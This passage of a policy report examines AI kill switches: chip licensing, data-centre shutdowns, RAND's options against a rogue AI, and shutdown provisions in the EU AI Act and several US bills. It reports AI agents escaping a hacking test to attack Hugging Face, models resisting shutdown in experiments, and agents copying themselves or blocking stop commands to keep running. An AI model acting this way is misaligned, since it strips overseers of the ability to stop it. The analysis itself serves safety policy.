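| 1 minute | 1 minute | 1.44 billion |

A 30-day licence would help against smuggling but would be far too slow to stop an attack. With a one-minute licence, any failure at the authority longer than a minute would stop every chip in the system, including those in hospitals. A longer licence with an emergency stop command would avoid this, but an owner who wanted to keep a chip running could block the command.

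The licence also applies to a chip, and the authority may not know which chips an agent is using. If it refuses to renew the licences for a whole data centre, it stops every customer's work there.

According to Axios, CNAS acknowledges that existing versions of the technology would need to withstand much more determined attempts to bypass them. It also wants countries with access to these chips to make sure all cutting-edge chips have the mechanism. Otherwise, buyers who didn't want a foreign authority to control their computers would choose chips without it.

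Nvidia has already faced this suspicion over a much weaker feature. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the company developed optional software that could indicate which country a chip is in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* adds that China's cybersecurity agency had questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denies having. Nvidia also told CNBC that "there is no kill switch" and that the software could not disable chips, according to a report reposted by Vietnam Star.

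Chips already sold are another problem, because a manufacturer can't add a security module to a finished chip, and an owner can refuse or remove a software substitute. Each year without licensing therefore adds to the stock of chips that it will never cover. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that computing power for AI would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If every new chip had needed a licence from the start of that period, unlicensed chips would make up a tenth of the total after the tenfold growth. They would still provide as much AI computing power as existed in 2025, enough to run a large number of agents.

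One way around this would be to make models that run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen copy wouldn't work on an old chip. Barnett and colleagues rate the idea's technological readiness as low, meaning it doesn't yet have a working prototype.

### Shutting down data centres

Governments could control the buildings without waiting for new chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. They rated how ready the technology is for each step a halt might require. Several of the steps would also help to stop a rogue agent:

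| Measure | Technological readiness |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of chips | High |
| Inspect data centres regularly or monitor them continuously | High |
| Monitor or restrict computing at the data centre, including with kill switches for chips | High |
| Move AI computing into a small number of declared data centres | Medium |
| Track a chip's location through its own hardware | Low |
| Monitor or restrict computing through the chips themselves | Low |
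| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

"High" means only that no technological obstacle remains. Governments would still need the legal power to enter a data centre, and rival governments would have to trust each other's inspections. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. An official who can shut down a data centre because of a rogue agent could also shut down one that hosts a newspaper or an opposition party.

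In an emergency, responders would have to find the machines running an agent before they could shut them down. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the agent's internet address or looking for signs of AI-written text. If the agent is running in a few data centres, they think shutting it down would be relatively straightforward. If it has spread to personal computers, they think tracking it down could be "effectively impossible", and they don't know whether anyone could shut it down.

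### RAND's assessment of global measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines much more extreme options that the United States could use alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of government. It considers shutting down the internet, destroying electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and releasing other AI systems to fight the rogue one.

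Vermeer describes three ways to shut down the internet, the first of which is to disrupt routing. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately managed networks, which announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of these large networks, but most are probably outside the country. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might automatically reverse it.

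The second option is to attack the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine are headquartered in the US. If all the root servers went down, most name lookups would probably fail after a day, as stored copies expired. Vermeer considers this the more feasible option, but an AI could get around it by using numerical addresses directly.

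The third proposal is to cut physical connections. More than 1,000 exchange points link networks, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some traffic, and cutting every connection is not feasible.

All three methods would isolate copies of the AI without removing them. People would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run power and water plants.

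The nuclear option would use explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses can create damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so a country would need about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land (15 million square kilometres). Even then, a windowless metal building could reduce the pulse inside it to a tenth of its strength, and data centres might be well protected. The pulses would probably damage power grids more than the AI's computers. Other nuclear powers might also interpret the explosions as an attack and retaliate.

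Vermeer also considers two kinds of defensive AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other measures, but they are highly speculative. Tight human control may leave a hunter too restricted to win, but giving it more freedom could turn it into a second rogue AI. The vermin would ideally have their own kill switch, which the rogue AI might discover and use against them.

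| Measure | What it would require | What would probably survive | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw internet routes | Control of nearly all the largest networks | Every copy, and perhaps some routes the AI set up | Loss of most online services |
| Shut down domain name servers | Control of 12 organisations | Every copy, with communication by numerical address | Most websites and services fail within about a day |
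| Cut exchange points and cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Every copy, with satellite and private links | Long disruption and physical repairs |
| Electromagnetic pulse | About 150 nuclear explosions for a tenth of the world's land | Shielded computers | Destroyed power grids and possible nuclear war |
| Defensive AI | Systems that don't yet exist | Unknown | Damage to ordinary computers, or a second rogue AI |

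Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and he considered only actions that one country could take alone. He concludes that faster local and national action, planned with other countries in advance, would be more promising. The global measures seem hard to justify except in the kind of catastrophe he assumes, and none of them would have been a reasonable response to the attack on Hugging Face.

Governments also shut down the internet for much smaller reasons. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) reports that countries disabled parts of the internet during student exams at least 16 times in 2024. Others have done so around elections, and India has had 855 recorded shutdowns. An international system that made shutdowns quicker would be useful to these governments even if no rogue AI ever appeared.

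### Whether partial coverage is enough

Jason Rebholz, a co-founder of Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today", and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends that organisations control their own agents and use ordinary security measures, such as attack detection, to keep other people's agents out. His company sells tools that show customers what their agents are doing, so it benefits from this advice. But Vermeer, who doesn't sell such tools, reached a similar conclusion about the internet.

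Supporters of wider controls can reply that a switch doesn't have to reach everything. Large providers and data centres have most of the computing power, so stopping them would remove most of what a swarm of agents could use.

Whether this is enough depends on how many agents it takes to cause serious harm. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, a switch covers 95% of them, and each agent needs its own eight-chip server. That leaves 500,000 chips outside the switch's reach. A swarm of 100,000 agents would need 800,000, so it could not run at full size. It also could not grow back as a botnet does after a sweep, because the covered chips would stay unavailable. But 700 agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, would need only 5,600 chips, or about 1% of those left. In practice they would need fewer, because several agents can share a server.

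Partial coverage is therefore a reasonable defence against a very large swarm but a poor one against a few hundred capable agents. It also works less well if the agents can choose where to run, since they would run on machines the switch doesn't cover. The owners of those machines may already be using them, however, which would leave only part of their computing capacity for the agents.

Local control also has gaps. Hugging Face could protect its own systems in July, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. If an attacker runs agents on servers whose operators won't cooperate, the targeted company has no equivalent of OpenAI to ask to stop them. Shared alerts and customer checks would help in many such cases without giving anyone a universal kill switch.

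### When the switch itself becomes a target

A central switch gives attackers a single thing to steal or break. Vermeer describes an example in internet routing, where some networks use digital certificates to prove that their route announcements are genuine. An attacker who compromised the system's top authority could revoke the certificates of the largest networks, and networks that check certificates would then reject their routes. The damage would be limited today because few networks have adopted the system, but would grow as more did. A shared revocation list for agents would have the same weakness.

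The risk depends on how the switch works. If chips stop when they receive a signed command, a thief with the signing key can stop them all, and an agent that blocks the command can keep running. If chips stop when a licence expires, a thief with the key can keep dangerous chips running, and anyone who disables the licensing authority until the licences expire can stop all of them.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much damage a switch would have to prevent to justify its risks. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone triggers it without good reason, by mistake or on purpose, and each unjustified shutdown costs $50 billion. These shutdowns would cost an average of $1 billion a year. If a real emergency has a 1% chance of happening each year and the switch works half the time, it must prevent $200 billion of damage each time it works to break even. Amodei's estimate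 of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from a swarm would be around that level or above it, but nobody has reliable figures for any of these quantities.

Dividing control between several parties reduces the risk that a thief could take control. For example, a stop command could require signatures from any three of five organisations. If each has an independent 5% chance of losing its key to a thief, the thief has about a 0.1% chance of getting at least three. If each has a 90% chance of answering in an emergency, at least three will answer about 99% of the time. The protection against theft would be much weaker if all five stored their keys in the same type of device, because one flaw could expose every key.

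## What laws and commitments on AI shutdown require

Lawmakers who want to require a kill switch have to decide who holds it, who can order its use, what triggers it and how much it shuts down, and they have made very different choices. Under the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it themselves, while a bill in the US House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. The EU requirement takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and none of the US bills had become law by late November 2026.

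### The Seoul commitments and California's vetoed bill

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Press reports called this promise a "kill switch", but the text doesn't mention one, and a company could keep the promise without being able to halt an agent that is already running. The commitments are voluntary, and each company judges for itself whether a model's risks are intolerable.

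California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million and used more than a set amount of computing, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to describe the conditions under which it would do so.

Under the bill, a full shutdown covered the model's training, the model itself and any modified versions, but only those under the developer's control. Developers who release open-weight models had worried that they would have to be able to stop copies on other people's machines, and this limit meant they would not. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models.

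Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require a shutdown capability.

### The EU's stop procedure

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act resembles the rules for emergency stops on machines. A company that provides a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

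The Act gives separate duties to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The people who can stop the system are therefore close to it and don't need a regulator's permission to act.

The safe-state requirement is valuable because it makes the provider think about half-finished work before an emergency. But Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't mention copied credentials or activity that continues afterward. A recruitment system might still comply if its stop button ended the process but left its access to applicants' files open.

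The article also covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, policing, education and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. The article would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not the invoice agent, even though the invoice agent can send the company's money to a fraudster.

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

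The Act also lets a national authority order a company to withdraw a dangerous high-risk system from the market, and lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. These powers are better suited to a product that turns out to be unsafe than to an attack in progress. A national authority may give a company up to 15 working days to comply, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted about 46 hours.

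### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed American proposal. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The text on Lieu's website is a draft from 13 July, but its coverage thresholds match those of the introduced bill as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Its reporting deadline and penalties also match those given by Broadband Breakfast.

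A company covered by the bill would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference on its model
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the government considers risky
- shut the model down

These are all provider-level stops, and companies that host their own models can already make most of them. The most interesting is suspending a use pattern, which would let a provider block every request resembling an attack that criminals had spread over 300 stolen accounts, without having to find each account. The suspension might also block people investigating the attack, as happened when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse its own records.

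The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill would establish this graduated framework, but under the draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security only has to consider requiring companies to be able to take these steps. If the final rules left out the milder measures, a company might have no tested way to do anything short of suspending accounts or stopping the model, even though any emergency order would have to be proportionate.

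The draft would give the government 90 days to write the rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down. Companies could therefore have to build the switch before the standards are published. The draft does not require them to test it with a drill.

### Which companies it would cover

The bill would apply to an AI system only if its training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company would also have to be offering the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, for the bill to apply. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

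These thresholds exempt small companies, but they may also exempt new models. If the bill counts each model's revenue separately, a model launched in March would have earned nothing in the previous year, so the bill wouldn't cover it until the following January at the earliest. Those first months are when developers know least about how a model behaves in use. Counting a company's revenue from all its models together would close this gap.

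The computing threshold could also change. The draft doesn't specify whether the "prevailing market price" is the price at the time of training or today's price. If it is today's price, a model that cost $150 million to train would no longer be covered once cloud prices had dropped by a third. The Secretary would have to update both definitions every year, which would let the government fix such problems but make it hard for a company near the threshold to know whether it will be covered.

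The company with the invoice agent would have no duties under the bill because it doesn't offer its agent to anyone else. The bill might cover the company's model provider. It might also cover a software company that built a popular product on a rented model, since the draft includes businesses that operate a system incorporating a covered model.

### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

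- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

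Only one of the bill's four triggers for an order requires harm, although Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as applying when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm". The other three let the government act before any harm occurs, but they also make the power very broad. For example, if a fraudster's email persuaded the invoice agent to pay a false bill, the agent would be pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. On a literal reading, this would be a loss-of-control scenario.

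The same problem affects reporting, because a company would have to report each covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Biyani and colleagues found that models did not comply in 1.4% of their responses to stop requests in real developers' sessions. If users of a popular coding agent sent it 100,000 stop requests a day, it would fail to stop 1,400 times at that rate. It isn't clear whether merely carrying on counts as interference with the instruction. If it does, the few reports that matter could easily get lost.

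A dangerous ability alone is not a covered incident under the bill, so the Secretary could order a suspension only if the model had also done one of the four things above. That limit would apply even to Claude Fable 5. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problem behind that model's suspension, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" because of the model's hacking abilities.

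### Whether the attack on Hugging Face would have counted

The sponsors also present the bill as a response to the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test. But an event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

An exclusion like this makes sense because companies would have a strong incentive to stop testing if each test run in which a model resisted shutdown were a covered incident. Researchers who study shutdown resistance try to make models resist, and in Palisade's experiments some models did so in about nine runs out of ten.

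Whether the exclusion covers the attack depends on what "outside" means. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents were no longer in one once they had reached Hugging Face's machines. On that reading, the attack happened outside the test. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on their assigned evaluation, so the whole episode was part of a structured test.

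A second difficulty is that, as Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers systems offered to third parties, but the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, so the government might have had authority over only those agents.

A third possible objection, weaker than the other two, is that the agents were pursuing an intended goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". But although OpenAI had told the agents to attack test programs, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

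The attack probably falls outside the bill as drafted, though a court could decide otherwise. The bill may fit the attack poorly because the draft dates from the day the attack ended, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. That timing also counts against the concern, mentioned in Reason, that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". Broadband Breakfast quoted the exclusion in November with the same wording as the draft, so the sponsors apparently kept it after learning of the attack. They could cover such attacks by ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects anyone else's systems.

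Even with a better definition, the government would not have had time to stop the attack. OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face ended the break-in. A report would have been due by 4 August, six days after OpenAI shut down the last known version of the experimental model.

### What happens after an order

The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency explains that the company would carry out the order itself, without giving officials access to its servers. It would act "as soon as practicable", notify users where it could, and confirm that it had finished. The government would then have to check that the company had complied, for example by examining its data or visiting its premises.

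The company would also have to preserve the model's parameters, or weights, and its operating records. This would keep evidence for investigators and let the company restart the model after a mistaken order. The model would still exist, so the company would need to protect the stored copy from theft.

An appeal would not suspend the order. It would work like this:

1. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider.
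2. The Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary does nothing, the request fails.
3. Separately, the company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

A company that used its full 48 hours could wait a week for the Secretary's answer with its model switched off. Keeping the order in force during that time makes sense if the model is dangerous, since it could do a lot of damage in a week. But the draft sets no expiry date for orders and no procedure for lifting them, so a company that had fixed the problem might have to go to court to restart its model. Requiring the Secretary to renew the order every few days would reduce this risk.

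Most violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions, including defying an order, up to $20 million a day. The higher penalty would deter smaller companies more than larger ones. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the penalty would soon ruin it. One that earns $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might find paying cheaper than complying. The government could also ask a court to enforce the law, which would probably matter more to a very large company than the fine.

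Another provision weakens the duty to have a working switch. Under the bill, a failure to comply that results from a technical defect isn't a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency could therefore escape a penalty by repairing it afterwards. A grace period is reasonable for a late form but not for an emergency stop, especially when the company has no duty to test the switch beforehand.

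### Whether companies or the government should decide

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The model's developer would be responsible for activating the switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He wanted Congress to understand the technology first and warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, such as tools that analyze drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

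Paul's medical example is a better argument for careful drafting than for having no law. If the law made the model's developer responsible for the switch, a doctor wouldn't have to build it, but a clinic would still need another way to check prescriptions while the model was off. Paul's objection to the procedure is stronger. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he told reporters the next day that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy". The problems in the House bill's definitions show that much depends on the wording, which senators would have had no chance to debate.

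Leaving the switch with companies allows a faster shutdown, because a company can see its own logs and stop its own model without first persuading three government officials. But a company loses money by stopping, and it may be slow to recognise a problem it has caused. OpenAI's staff had a correct diagnosis on 27 June and let the test continue. Kennedy's approach would not have changed that decision, because OpenAI already had the means to stop the test.

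A government order helps when a company understands the danger and refuses to act. None of the 2026 incidents is a clear example. Thierer told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to respond immediately to a cyber intrusion, and the July timetable supports his view. He also fears that companies would do only the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the House bill, argues that companies able to shut down their agents will win customers from those that can't. If he is right, the case for a law seems weaker, but customers would need to be able to check whether a switch works, and companies have published almost no test results. A law requiring shutdown drills and publication of the results would help customers check, whoever had the power to order a shutdown.

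A government could also misuse this power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. Any administration could be tempted to use such broad triggers against a company it disliked. The House bill requires a proportionate order and a report to Congress, and it allows court review, but the report and court review come only after the model is off.

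Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Both Kennedy's bill and Lieu's would meet that demand, so the poll doesn't show who voters think should order a shutdown. The two approaches are compatible. A company could be required to keep a tested switch and use it when it cannot explain a serious alert, while the government kept a narrower power to act if the company refused.

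### The other bills and their progress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill. The act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

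This power applies to a future risk, whereas Lieu's applies only after an incident. It also covers development, so it would fit an experimental model like the one in the July attack much better. But officials would have to predict a catastrophe, which is harder to prove or to challenge in court than a past event.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that the proposal described in a summary Trahan released on 19 November would instead let states keep laws with stronger protections. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

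The Stop Rogue AI Act would set federal guidelines for how organisations track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The guidelines would help a company find an agent before trying to stop it, but WLRN's coverage doesn't mention any power to order a shutdown.

| Text | Who holds the switch | Who can order its use | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Nobody; the text requires no switch | The company, which decides whether to proceed | Risk above the company's own threshold | Voluntary, since May 2024 |
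| SB 1047 | Developers and large computing clusters | Mainly the developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing a high-risk system | The same people | Their own judgement | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large providers | The provider or the Secretary of Homeland Security | For a government order, a covered incident | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
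| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers | The developer | Loss of control | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | No switch described | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees in September; revision proposed in November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations, under guidelines | No order power described | None described | Announced on 9 September 2026; not introduced a week later |

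The bills' prospects are uncertain. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the Senate's AI bills to advance, and Kennedy told Fox News there was "no appetite" among Republicans. Lieu's bill has slightly better chances. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it.

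### Copies that no order would reach

These texts put their duties on people and companies that a regulator can identify. That works for the invoice agent, because a regulator can find its owner and model provider, but not for a copy running on a server rented under a false name. Semafor raises this problem in its report on the House bill, noting that models might copy themselves across the internet to avoid being switched off.

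One of the bill's triggers for an order is a loss-of-control scenario, which includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. If the model had already used that access to put a copy on someone else's machine, the developer could obey the order fully and stop every customer's access while the copy kept running.

Open-weight models create the same gap without any theft. The bill leaves them mostly to later rules. Under the bill, the Secretary would consider how a company makes its weights available when deciding whom to cover. A rule could require the developer to stop its hosted service, but it couldn't give the developer control of files that others have downloaded. If 40 companies hosted the same open-weight model and only one earned $500 million from it, an order could stop that company's service, but its customers could move to the other 39.

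SB 1047's duty on operators of computing clusters would have covered some copies of a model running on rented machines, no matter who had developed it, but not copies on a private server or a cluster abroad.

The FBI had warrants to remove PlugX, but only from computers in the United States. Neither the EU's Article 14 nor Lieu's bill creates a comparable power to remove an AI agent from a third party's computer. A government that found a copy of an agent on such a computer would have to rely on its existing laws and on the cooperation of the country where the computer was located.
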